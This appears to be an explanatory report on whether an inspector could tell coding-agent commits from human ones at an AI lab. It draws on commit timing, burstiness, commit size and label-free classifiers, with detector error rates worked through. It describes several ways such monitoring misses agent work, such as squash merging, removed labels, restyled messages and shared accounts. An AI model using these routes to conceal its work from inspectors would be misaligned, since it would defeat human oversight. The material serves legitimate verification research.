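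*Autoreflection* (2026) suggests why an automated account may keep irregular hours. The agent may reply whenever another user mentions it, a service may limit how often it can act, or its owner may shut the laptop or run out of tokens (the units of text that AI services charge for). The same would apply to coding agents. If commits arrived at exactly the same minute of every hour for a week, automation would be by far the best explanation, but irregular commits could come from either a person or an agent.

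The longest daily quiet period is the longest stretch of the day without commits. It should pick up overnight agents better than the other two measures, because people have to sleep. But measuring it one day at a time works badly for accounts with few commits. An agent that made ten commits a day at random times would have a longest gap of about seven hours on average, which looks like a night's sleep. At fifty commits a day, the average would be about two hours.

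A better method is to put several months of one person's commits on a single 24-hour clock and find the longest stretch that contains less than, say, 1% of them. Random gaps fall at different times each day and disappear when the days are combined, but the gap left by regular sleep remains. This has to be done person by person because, in a whole project, different people's late nights fill the gap even when nobody uses an agent.

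Suppose Lindqvist never commits between 11 pm and 7 am, and her overnight agent starts making 5% of the commits under her name, spread evenly over those eight hours. The stretch containing 1% of her commits would shrink from more than eight hours to less than two, while her off-hours share would hardly change.

Such commits would often appear under her name. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Copilot and Devin have bot accounts, but that a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code comes from the account of whoever started the agent. An inspector who found commits throughout Lindqvist's usual quiet period could check whether she was travelling, on call or awake, and then ask what had made the commits. But her history would still have a quiet period if she squash merged the agent's work each morning and the lab discarded the original commits, or if she used only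 supervised agents, however many she ran.

### From window share to agent share

If people and agents did have different daily patterns, an inspector could try to estimate the agent share, which is the fraction of all commits that agents made. Suppose that a lab's staff place 60% of their commits in the eight-hour window, as in the average human project. Suppose also that its agents commit evenly around the clock from Monday to Friday and stop at weekends, so 33% of their commits fall in the window. If agents make a fraction *p* of all commits, the lab's overall window share *w* is

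$$w = (1-p)\times 60\% + p\times 33\%$$

If the inspector observes a window share of 50%, then *p* = (60 − 50) / (60 − 33), or about 37%.

That estimate is less precise than it looks, because 50% is also an ordinary result for a project without agents. The standard deviation among the human projects was 12 percentage points, so one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 48% to 72%. The implied agent share depends heavily on where in that range the lab's own staff would fall. It also depends on whether the agents work at weekends, which would lower the share of their commits in the window to 24%.

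| Staff's own window share | Implied agent share if agents work weekdays only | Implied agent share if agents work all week |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | None | None |
| 54% | 19% | 13% |
| 60% | 37% | 28% |
| 66% | 48% | 38% |
| 72% | 56% | 46% |

With 10,000 independent commits, chance would move the observed window share by only about one point either way, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. Collecting more commits would not solve this, but records from the same staff before they used agents would narrow the uncertainty considerably. If those records showed a window share between 57% and 63%, the estimate for weekday agents would run from 29% to 43%. The inspector would still have to rule out longer working hours, since staff who moved to 80-hour weeks could also bring the share down to 50%.

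The calculation also counts only agents that work around the clock. If half of the agents' commits came from supervised agents with the same hours as the staff, agents overall would place 46.5% of their commits in the window. An observed 50% would then imply an agent share of 74% instead of 37%. If all the agents were supervised, the window share could stay at 60% even if agents made every commit in the lab.

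## Do agents commit in recognisable bursts?

People commit in bursts, so a burst alone is not a sign of a coding agent, even if agents, as one might expect, make dense clusters of commits during tasks and leave long gaps between them.

In *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects*, Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014) measured the gaps between consecutive commits by the same person. Their data cover 8.7 million commits and end in March 2008, long before coding agents existed. The average gap was 3.2 days, but the median was only 1.67 hours, and 44.8% of gaps were shorter than an hour. If people had committed at random moments with the same average gap, only about 1.3% of gaps would have been that short. Kolassa and colleagues suggest that many people split one piece of work into several commits, or commit again quickly to repair a change that broke the software.

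### Why people work in bursts

Events that happen independently at a constant rate form a Poisson process, in which very long gaps are rare. If the average gap is one hour, about one gap in 22,000 lasts more than ten hours. Human activity has far more long gaps than this, a pattern called a heavy tail, and researchers disagree about the cause.

Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, explains bursts of human activity by how people choose what to do next. In the model, a person keeps a short list of tasks, always does the one with the highest priority, and then replaces it with a new task of random priority. The tasks left on the list mostly have low priority, so a new task is often done at once, while a few old ones wait for a very long time. The probability of a wait of length τ falls roughly in proportion to 1/τ, which is also how the gaps between one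 user's e-mails were distributed. A list of two tasks is enough to produce this heavy tail, but it disappears if the person does tasks in the order they arrived or picks them at random.

The model predicts how long a task waits, not the gap between two actions. Barabási connects the two by showing that the same user's reply times also followed a 1/τ curve. But a later paper, Goh and Barabási's *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, leaves queueing models out of its comparison of gaps because they describe waiting times.

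Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2008) give a rival account that doesn't require people to rank anything, in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*. They assume that people start e-mail sessions at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week. Once a session starts, the person sends several more messages in quick succession, then returns to the slower rate. Short gaps within sessions, longer ones between sessions and still longer ones overnight and at weekends together produce what looks like a heavy tail.

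They tested this on 394 e-mail accounts at a European university. At the 5% significance level, they rejected their own model for one account and a 1/τ curve with a cutoff for 344. Their model's flexibility may explain part of this advantage, because they estimated its daily pattern, weekly pattern and session lengths from each user's own e-mails. They prefer their model to one that combines priorities with daily cycles because theirs is simpler, but they did not test the combined model.

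*Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011) rescaled time to remove the daily and weekly cycles from phone records, and most users' calls were still bursty. This is evidence that the cycles don't fully explain burstiness. It is less of a problem for Malmgren and colleagues' model, which would still have sessions with the cycles removed.

Both explanations can also apply to agents. An agent that always takes the most urgent item from a backlog fits Barabási's model, and if someone starts an agent several times during a working day, its commits will follow that person's work sessions and stop at night.

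### Measuring burstiness

The usual measure of burstiness, as Kim and Jo (2016) give it in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, is

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where μ is the mean of the gaps between events and σ is their standard deviation. B is −1 when all gaps are equal, about 0 for a Poisson process, and close to 1 when a few enormous gaps separate dense clusters.

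Here are three invented sequences, each with eleven commits in ten hours. The average gap is 60 minutes in all of them.

| Source of commits | Gaps in minutes | σ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular scheduler | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | −1 |
| Random arrivals | 36, 3, 113, 17, 63, 201, 10, 48, 26, 83 | 57 | −0.02 |
| Person working in sessions | 8, 12, 5, 270, 10, 6, 15, 250, 9, 15 | 100 | 0.25 |

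For the person, B is (100 − 60) / (100 + 60), or 0.25. That is low for such an obviously clustered day because B has a ceiling in short sequences. With *n* gaps it cannot exceed (√(*n*−1) − 1) / (√(*n*−1) + 1), which is 0.5 for ten gaps and 0.82 for a hundred. Kim and Jo correct for this with

$$A_n = \frac{br - a}{(b-2)r + a}$$

where *r* is σ/μ, *a* is √(*n*−1) and *b* is √(*n*+1). This version can reach 1 at any length. The person's corrected score is 0.49. An inspector comparing an engineer who has made 40 commits with an account that has made 4,000 would need the corrected version.

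*Bursts and Triggers* (Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best human baseline. It reports the uncorrected B for 51 open-source projects with histories ending by November 2024. Individual developers averaged 0.39. Shuffling the timestamps within each project lowered the average to 0.13, so the clustering came from how individuals work and not just from how busy the project was at the time. The result depends heavily on which developers are included. B was 0.46 for the most active tenth and 0.12 for everyone, probably in part because people with few commits cannot score high.

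Whole projects were burstier than individuals, with an average B of 0.54. Merging many independent streams of commits would normally bring B closer to 0, but developers on a project share working hours and react to one another. In 28 of the 51 projects, Qarkaxhija and colleagues found more chains of unusually fast responses than chance would produce. In these chains, one developer edits a colleague's code, the colleague soon commits, and someone else then reacts to that commit.

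Many contributors to these public projects go weeks without committing. Salaried researchers who commit every weekday have fewer long gaps, so they may well have a lower B. There appears to be no published figure for a private lab.

### What an agent run should look like

The timing of agents' commits is likely to differ from that of humans' in three ways. Within a task, an agent should commit at short and fairly even intervals, because it doesn't stop for breaks or meetings. Tasks should overlap, because one person can start many agents at once. And because an agent doesn't get tired, the gaps between its commits should be no longer in the tenth hour than in the first.

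B is a poor way to detect the first of these. Suppose Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer, starts an agent three times in one day, and it commits every four minutes while it runs. The gaps might be 4, 4, 4, 284, 4, 4, 4, 284, 4 and 4 minutes. The average is again 60, and B is 0.30, close to the 0.25 for the person working in sessions. In both cases, the two long pauses account for most of the standard deviation, and the agent's pauses lasted as long as Lindqvist chose to wait before restarting it.

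Dropping every gap longer than an hour separates the agent from the person much better. The agent's B falls to −1, because its remaining gaps are identical, and the person's falls to −0.48. Real agents would be less regular. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, for example to run tests, receives the result and decides what to do next. A slow test or an unanswered request for permission lengthens the gap between commits.

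B doesn't measure the length of the gaps, which also matters. An agent that commits in the same pattern as a person but ten times as fast has the same B, because σ and μ both shrink by the same factor.

No published study appears to have tested burstiness, within runs or overall, as a way to detect coding agents. Researchers could do this with public data. AIDev, the largest collection of agent pull requests, doesn't include commit times, but *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) retrieved them from GitHub for the pull requests that changed test files. It used the times to study when agents add tests and did not report the gaps between commits. The evidence for each of the three expectations is therefore indirect.

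### What agents' pull requests show

In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five agents had made by 22 June 2025. For GitHub Copilot, they could measure how long the agent took to finish after a pull request was opened. Half of the jobs took less than 12.8 minutes and three quarters less than 18.5 minutes, but one in twenty took more than an hour.

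This is close to the length of the whole run, because Copilot opens its pull request before doing the work. Haque and colleagues found that in 99% of Copilot's pull requests with tests, the commits present when the pull request opened changed no files. If an agent makes four commits in a 12.8-minute run, the gaps between them average less than about four minutes. People also leave gaps that short when they fix a typo or split up finished work. Kolassa and colleagues' hourly breakdown doesn't distinguish a four-minute gap from a fifty-minute one.

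Li and colleagues contrast Copilot's speed with that of Apache Foundation projects, where people take over five days to resolve more than half of major issues. This exaggerates the difference because an issue may sit untouched for most of those days, while Copilot's time is measured only from when the agent starts. The Copilot times are also from early 2025. Robbes and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can do alone doubles every seven months, so runs at a frontier lab in late 2026 may be much longer.

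The number of commits per run is less clear. Haque and colleagues report that agents often make several before opening a pull request, but give no average. Agents also differ in how much of their work becomes visible. When an agent's initial submission included a test file, later commits changed that file in 4% of cases for Codex, 45% for Copilot and 59% for Devin. People may have made some of those later commits, as the researchers could not reliably distinguish human commits from agent commits.

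Codex's low figure is consistent with how developers use it. Robbes and colleagues explain that developers usually refine its work privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot revises in public. The median Codex pull request with tests closed less than a minute after it opened. Someone studying only the public record would see a finished change merged almost at once, with little sign of how long the agent had worked, though an inspector with access to a lab's internal systems might see more.

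*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) proposes measuring parallel work by counting pairs of pull requests in the same repository whose open periods overlap, with an optional margin of one, three or seven days on either side. This count would overstate how many agents run at once, because an open pull request may be waiting for review. Devin's pull requests with tests, for example, took a median of 39 hours to close. Commits made minutes apart under one name, alternating between several unrelated tasks for hours, would be stronger evidence of parallel work.

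No data seem to exist on whether the gaps between an agent's commits lengthen during a run. Agents do seem to have delays of their own, judging by the slowest Copilot jobs. Li and colleagues think these delays may come from slow starts, installing other software or limits on requests to the model. A run of commits that slows down is therefore not necessarily the work of a person getting tired.

### 164 pull requests in five days

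The most striking burst in AIDev comes from Chronicle-Wire, an open-source Java library. *The Rise of AI Teammates* reports in its abstract that one developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years without one.

The paper's detailed account gives slightly different figures. The developer submitted 164 pull requests with Codex in the five days from 30 May to 3 June 2025, only three of which were weekdays. The 176 human-written pull requests used for comparison span about three and a half years, from November 2021 to May 2025. The rate therefore rose from about four a month to 33 a day. The abstract attributes all 176 to the same developer, but the detailed account doesn't say who wrote them. If colleagues wrote some of them, the developer's own increase was larger.

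This is an extreme case the researchers picked out. Codex users in the dataset averaged about ten pull requests each in the five weeks after its release. The changes were also simpler, with 9.1% altering the code's cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through it), compared with 23.3% of the earlier human-written ones. The total of 164 doesn't prove that several agents ran in parallel, because a single agent could have finished them all in 35 hours at Copilot's median of 12.8 minutes per job.

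Codex credits its work to the developer, so an inspector without agent labels would see one person suddenly working at an implausible rate. That change from the person's own history points to an agent, and the inspector can notice it without calculating B. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for changes in the rate of commits or pull requests as one way to find unlabelled agent work. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that such methods need careful evaluation. A script that makes the same small edit in a hundred places could cause a similar jump without any AI.

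### What erases a burst, or creates a false one

Squash merging hides bursts the most, because it combines a run's commits into one, leaving no gaps to measure. The remaining gaps in the main history reflect when people approved the work.

Rebasing can make a person's commits look like a burst from an agent. If a developer rebases twelve commits that she wrote over a week, their committer dates end up seconds apart. An analysis of bursts should therefore use the author dates, which still span the week. Haque and colleagues used committer dates because they wanted to know when each commit joined the pull request.

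Pushing commits in batches causes a similar error in the server's log. Developers commit on their own computers and later push the commits to a shared server. If Lindqvist works on a train and pushes eight commits when she arrives, the log records all eight as arriving together, while the commits keep their original dates. Some developers let an agent edit the files but make every commit themselves, so the gaps between commits reflect the developer's timing rather than the agent's.

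When several agents share an account, their rhythms mix. Suppose three agents each commit every 12 minutes, and the second and third start five and seven minutes after the first. The account's gaps are 5, 2, 5, 5, 2 and 5 minutes, which give a B of −0.48. This matches the score for the person's within-session gaps earlier, even though each agent alone would score −1. Grouping the commits by branch (the separate line of work that a pull request comes from) would recover the three regular sequences if each agent had its own branch.

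## Are agents' changes larger than people's?

Squash merging erases the time gaps between commits, but an inspector can still measure how many lines each merged change contains. In public repositories, the typical agent commit is somewhat larger than the typical human one, but people's commits vary so widely in size that the two ranges mostly overlap.

### Sizes in the same repositories

Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, made during three 15-month periods: March 2020 to June 2021, before AI coding assistants; September 2023 to December 2024, when developers had assistants but hardly any agents; and June 2025 to August 2026, the agent era. Every repository existed before the first period, had at least 400 commits in each period, and had received a pull request from an agent. In the agent era, about 6% of the commits carried a label from one of the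 five agents.

| Group | Period | Commits | Median changed lines | Mean changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2020–21 | 2,504,139 | 16 | 685 |
| Human | 2023–24 | 2,509,950 | 16 | 621 |
| Human | 2025–26 | 2,654,096 | 21 | 720 |
| Claude Code | 2025–26 | 141,034 | 60 | 635 |
| Copilot | 2025–26 | 27,179 | 26 | 796 |
| Cursor | 2025–26 | 1,160 | 41 | 242 |

Each mean here is a group's total changed lines divided by its number of commits. The other two agents, Devin and Google's Jules, made fewer than 400 commits between them.

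The median Claude Code commit is almost three times as large as the median human commit from the same period, while the median Copilot commit is only slightly larger than the human one. The size of Claude Code's commits is therefore a poor guide to the size of Copilot's.

These medians pool all the repositories, so the gap could arise because Claude Code is popular in projects where everyone makes large commits. Horikawa and colleagues therefore also compared agents with people within each repository, using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random agent commit is larger than a random human one, minus the probability that it is smaller. Zero means no difference, and 1 means every agent commit is larger than every human one.

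For lines added, the median repository had a delta of 0.218 for Claude Code and 0.108 for Copilot. By the usual thresholds, the first is a small effect and the second is negligible. Counting ties as half, a Claude Code commit adds more lines than a human one about 61% of the time, and a Copilot commit does about 55% of the time. The invented commit by Mara Lindqvist near the start of this reference changed 63 lines. That makes it larger than the median Claude Code commit, but she could easily have written it herself.

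Commit messages differ far more than the code does. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10. Cliff's delta for word count is 0.693, so the agent's message is longer about 85% of the time. Message length also provides most of the signal for detectors trained on these commits. But it depends on the tool's default style, which a developer can change with one instruction.

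### Why averages mislead

Most human commits are small, but a few are very large. In *A Model of the Commit Size Distribution of Open Source*, Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014) measured the sizes of the 8.7 million commits used in their study of gaps. The median was 16 lines, the 90th percentile was 261 and the 95th was about 605. The mean was 466, so more than nine in ten commits were smaller than average. In *The dominance of small code contributions*, Riehle (2008) found that over a quarter of the commits in the same collection were one, two or three lines long.

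Kolassa and colleagues found that a generalised Pareto distribution fits these sizes well. Under it, the probability that a commit is larger than *x* lines is

$$P(X > x) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where θ is 0.5, σ is about 13.9 and ξ, which controls how slowly the tail falls, is about 1.6. For large *x* the probability is roughly proportional to *x* to the power −0.625, so commits above 10,000 lines are about a quarter as common as commits above 1,000.

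A distribution like this with ξ of 1 or more has no finite mean. The average keeps rising as the sample grows, because an occasional new commit outweighs thousands of others. The researchers fitted the curve only up to the 95th percentile, and any real repository has a largest commit and therefore a finite average, but averages of commit size are still very unstable.

Very large commits also raise the mean for agents. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 790 Claude Code commits. The median commit added 70 lines and the mean was 3,743. The largest added 1.6 million lines, which accounts for more than half of that mean. In Horikawa's data, the human mean is higher than Claude Code's, so comparing means would suggest that people make larger commits.

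This wide spread is also why the median can almost triple while Cliff's delta stays small. If agents' commits followed the Pareto curve above with every size multiplied by three, a random agent commit would be larger than a random human one only about 65% of the time, which gives a delta of 0.30. On the same curve, a delta of 0.218 corresponds to agent commits a little more than twice as large as human ones. Part of the threefold gap may therefore come from which projects use Claude Code, although the comparison is inexact because the medians are based on changed lines and the delta only on added lines.

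Commit sizes in company code have a similar distribution. In *Developer Belief vs. Reality*, Riehle, Kolassa and Salim (2014) studied a mature product and 122 young research projects at SAP, a large German software company. Commits of one to three lines were again the most common, but the 90th percentile was 461.5 lines, compared with 261 in open source. The shape of the distribution probably carries over to a private AI lab, but a cutoff taken from public projects could flag too many commits. Intuition is also unreliable, since the 73 developers the researchers surveyed gave a median guess of 50 lines for the average open-source commit, about a ninth of the true figure.

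Very large commits often have innocent causes:

- A developer copies an outside library into the project, adding thousands of lines that nobody on the team wrote.
- A tool generates code, or updates a file that lists the exact version of every dependency.
- A formatter changes the indentation or line breaks in every file.
- Someone adds a dataset, or imports an old project whole.
- A squash merge combines weeks of work by several people.

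*The commit size distribution of open-source software* (Arafat and Riehle, 2009) used size to sort commits into single focused changes, combined contributions from a team, and reorganisations of the repository. An inspector could remove many of the distortions in commit size by counting only source files, ignoring changes in spacing and leaving out copied libraries. The same rules would have to apply to agents, which also change a lot besides code. Of the 790 sampled Claude Code commits, 296 changed documentation and 287 changed data files.

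### Why studies disagree

Robbes and colleagues found a clear difference in commit size across a broader set of projects than Horikawa's. The median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11, though the median number of files changed was two for both. Commits that added five lines or fewer were 36% less common among AI-assisted commits than among human ones, and commits that added more than 1,000 were 90% more common. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also found that AI commits were larger, in a much smaller sample, with a median of 52 added lines compared with 28 for human commits.

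Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. In their data, commits with AI involvement touched fewer files and changed fewer lines than human commits.

| | Robbes and colleagues | Horikawa and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI use | Agent label on the commit or its pull request | Agent label on the commit | Comment in the code crediting an AI tool |
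| Tools | Dozens of coding agents | Five coding agents, mostly Claude Code | Eleven AI tools, mostly ChatGPT |
| Dates of AI commits | January 2025 to February 2026 | June 2025 to August 2026 | Up to December 2025 |
| Human comparison | Other commits, pooled across projects | Same repository, same period | Same repository, before its first known AI commit |
| AI commits are | Larger | Slightly larger | Smaller |

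The reversal most likely comes from differences in what counts as AI involvement. A comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" usually means that a developer asked a chatbot for a function, pasted it into a file and committed it. The person still decided what to put in the commit. An agent label often means that the agent edited the files itself. Mao and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about people who credit a chatbot in their code, but weak evidence about agents.

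Comparing commits within repositories doesn't explain the reversal, because Horikawa and colleagues did that too and still found larger agent commits. The age of the human commits doesn't explain it either. Mao and colleagues took human commits from before each project's first known AI commit, when they were probably smaller, and that should have made the AI commits look larger.

Their matching method may have contributed to this result, though. They started with a piece of AI code, found human code of similar length in the same repository, and then compared the commits the two came from. A commit that touches many files has more pieces of code that could be matched, so the method could favour large human commits.

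The difference in *Agentic Much?* probably overstates how much agents increase commit size. If any part of a squash-merged pull request came from an agent, the whole commit could count as AI-assisted. The agents also did different work. New features made up 36% of the sampled Claude Code commits, compared with 17% in an earlier study of human commits, while routine chores such as updating build scripts made up 7%, compared with 31%. Features usually need more new code than chores, so a lab's product team could make larger commits than its maintenance team even if neither used agents.

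The unit of comparison can also reverse the answer. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared whole pull requests and found that people's were larger, touched more files and contained more commits than agents'. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests touched fewer files, but the difference was negligible.

These results are compatible with larger agent commits. If Lindqvist opens a pull request with five 20-line commits and an agent opens one with a single 60-line commit, the agent's commit is three times as large as each of hers, but its pull request is smaller. In a lab that squash-merges every pull request, each commit in the main history is a whole pull request, so the agents' commits could look smaller than people's.

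### Human commits have grown

The median human commit in Horikawa's repositories was 16 lines in both earlier periods and 21 in the agent era. Claude Code's median is 3.75 times the human median from 2020–21 but 2.9 times the one from 2025–26. For Copilot, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2. An inspector who used the old baseline would overstate the difference between agents and the people who work alongside them, and might mistake a change in how everyone works for an effect of agents.

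Most of the growth came after 2024, and it was widespread. Horikawa and colleagues scored how consistently repositories moved in one direction, from −1 to 1. For lines added, the score rose from 0.127 between the first two periods to 0.693 between the second and third.

Two explanations are plausible. Developers may be making larger changes themselves, perhaps with help from autocompletion, in which case recent human commits are the right comparison. Some unlabeled commits may also be agents' work, and a baseline that includes them would understate the difference between agents and people.

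Unlabelled agents could explain the median's growth to 21 lines on their own, but only if they made roughly a fifth of the commits classed as human. That is more than three times the share that carries a label. The estimate assumes that their commits are as large as Claude Code's labelled ones, that people's own median is still 16 lines, and that both groups follow the Pareto shape.

The human group is probably even less reliable in newer projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied projects created after August 2025 and found that recognised agents helped with close to 30% of commits in the median project that used them, compared with about 10% in older projects. It also found strong signs that some of the agents' work had been missed.

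An inspector who has to fall back on a frontier lab's commits from before it used agents should expect them to be somewhat smaller than what people would write today.

### Would research code show a difference?

These comparisons all use general software projects, but the proposed agreements are about AI research, where an important change can be very short. *MOLT* (2026) describes a framework for training language models by reinforcement learning. Its developers added GSPO, a published training method, in 34 lines across two files. A change that affected several stages of training took fewer than 300 lines. The developers designed the framework to keep such changes short, so the same work could take more lines elsewhere.

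Many research changes are smaller still. A researcher may change only a learning rate or a batch size and rerun the experiment. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) traces research decisions in public repositories with a method that covers values people change once, edit back and forth, or test across a range.

Agents make the same kind of edit. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly tried to improve one training file. One accepted edit changed one number in the settings of the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model's weights. Another replaced two lines that define how the model normalises its internal values. Either edit would have been the same size if Lindqvist had made it.

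The way agents run experiments may even make their commits smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) instructs an agent to edit the training file, commit, run the experiment, keep the commit if the result improves and revert it otherwise, and repeat. With one-hour runs, that would produce 24 mostly small commits a day. If a lab handed its experiments to such agents, its median commit could get smaller.

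Other research setups leave fewer commits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent made one commit for each hypothesis it accepted and recorded rejected ones only in a research log. Differences between its commits and those of a researcher who commits every attempt would reflect record-keeping as much as the work itself.

Nobody seems to have measured whether agents' research commits differ in size from people's. A difference would be hard to find in experiment code, where both people and agents make many edits of only a line or two. It is more likely to appear in the lab's supporting software, such as data pipelines and internal tools, which is closer to what the public studies measured. An inspector should analyse the two kinds of code separately, because running more experiments would lower the lab's overall median commit size whether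 people or agents did the work.

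## How well can a single commit be classified once agent labels are removed?

Agents' commits tend to be somewhat larger than people's, but the sizes overlap far too much to tell from size alone who made a particular commit. Researchers have therefore built detectors that combine size with the commit message and the code itself. An inspector would need a similar detector even at a lab that hid nothing, because agent labels are easy to miss.

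*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted agent labels across more than 180 million repositories. In data from October 2025, a search for Claude Code's bot account found 28,154 commits. Also searching commit messages for Claude's co-author line or a "Generated with Claude Code" notice raised the total to 850,157. The bot account alone identifies only 3.3% of the labelled commits in that data, and 4.0% in data from April 2026.

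Codex is even harder to find this way. AIDev lists 814,522 Codex pull requests made by July 2025, but the census found only 843 Codex commits. Khosravani and Mockus explain that projects usually squash-merge Codex's pull requests, which erases the attribution from the commit record.

Some agents also leave traces outside the commit record. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the April 2026 data contain 21,078 projects with that file or a Claude settings folder. In 36% of these projects, no commit carried a Claude label. Developers may have set up the agent and never used it, or used it without attribution, so such a file would justify further investigation but wouldn't establish that the agent was used.

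Labels can be wrong as well as missing. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, every match on a bot account was genuine, but only 75% of the October 2025 matches in commit messages were. Some matches on author names were for people named Claude. In March 2026, a change to Visual Studio Code began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to the commits of developers who had not used Copilot, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Microsoft reversed the default after complaints. A lab has no reason to forge an agent label, but its software may have added one by mistake.

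### Hiding the labels from a detector

To test a detector, researchers need commits whose authors they already know, so Horikawa and colleagues used labelled agent commits and hid the labels from the detectors. For comparison, they used commits from the same period that had no agent label and did not come from an ordinary bot.

They first deleted every line that credited an agent, marked the code as tool-generated, linked to a tool's website or came from a vendor's template. They replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. Then they took 39 measurements of each commit. Ten described the message, including its length and formatting, and the rest covered file types, the shape of the change, coding style and the vocabulary of the code. After dropping measurements that largely duplicated others, they had 32, none of which used the hour, weekday or date.

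The main detector used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Another used TF-IDF, which gives each word in a commit more weight if it is rare in other commits, and a simple statistical model that scored the commit from these weights.

Horikawa and colleagues trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising projects where Claude Code is popular. They also fixed each detector's cutoff, the score above which it flags a commit, before running the test.

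Finally, the test kept the natural mix of commits, with agents having made 5.9% of the 2.7 million. Many detectors are tested on equal numbers of agent and human examples, which makes their flags look much more reliable than they would be in use.

| Detector | Evidence | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF | Message and code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
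| TF-IDF | Message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF | Code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

The TF-IDF classifier had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it scored a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But its precision was 0.332, so about two thirds of the commits it flagged came from the human group. Using the code as well as the message did not improve the AUC.

Language models did not do much better. Horikawa and colleagues gave 16 labelled examples to OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and asked it to score 4,000 commits with the labels hidden. Its AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost on the same commits, and the difference could be due to chance. CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on code, had the best result on this sample, 0.852, when it read only the commit messages. When it read only the code changes, it scored 0.589, not far above the 0.5 expected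 from guessing.

### What a flag means

A detector can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the commits it flags, because human commits are much more common than agent commits. Suppose an inspector runs XGBoost on 10,000 commits with the same agent share as the test, so that 590 come from agents and 9,410 from people. With a recall of 0.473, it flags about 279 of the agent commits. With a precision of 0.184, it flags about 1,520 commits in total, so about 1,240 of them are human commits.

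| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 279 | 311 | 590 |
| Human commits | 1,240 | 8,170 | 9,410 |

XGBoost flags 13% of the 9,410 human commits and 47% of the 590 agent commits, so it flags about 1,220 human commits and 280 agent commits. If Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer, had typical habits and wrote everything by hand, the detector would still flag about one in eight of her commits.

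A stricter cutoff still flags more human commits than agent commits. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, precision was 0.316 and recall was 0.053. An inspector who examined the 100 highest-scoring of the 10,000 commits would find about 32 from agents and 68 from people, and would miss about 558 other agent commits.

The value of a flag also depends on how much agents are used at the lab. If *p* is the agent share and XGBoost's error rates stay the same, its precision is

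$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.473\,p}{0.473\,p + 0.131\,(1-p)}$$

| Agent share | Flagged commits that are agents' | Unflagged commits that are agents' |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 5.9% | 18% | 4% |
| 30% | 61% | 21% |
| 75% | 92% | 65% |

At a lab that mostly complied with a ban on agents, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. If agents made three quarters of the commits, 92% of flagged commits would be agents' work, but so would 75% of commits picked at random. Most unflagged commits would also be agents' work.

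Some common measures hide this problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for agent and human commits, weighting each by its number of commits. A rule that called every commit human would have a weighted F1 of 0.912 without identifying any agent commits. TF-IDF scored only slightly higher, at 0.919, and XGBoost scored lower, at 0.875.

### Long messages and large changes

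Most of the signal comes from the length of the commit message, followed by the size of the change. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the message measurements, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Removing any other group of measurements barely changed it. A detector that used only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached an AUC of 0.789, almost as good as using all 32 measurements.

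They then checked how well agent commits could be told apart from human commits of similar size. They paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, and in the same size ranges, such as 11 to 50 or 51 to 200 words for message length. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot's commits were still easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF. Using only the code, TF-IDF scored 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

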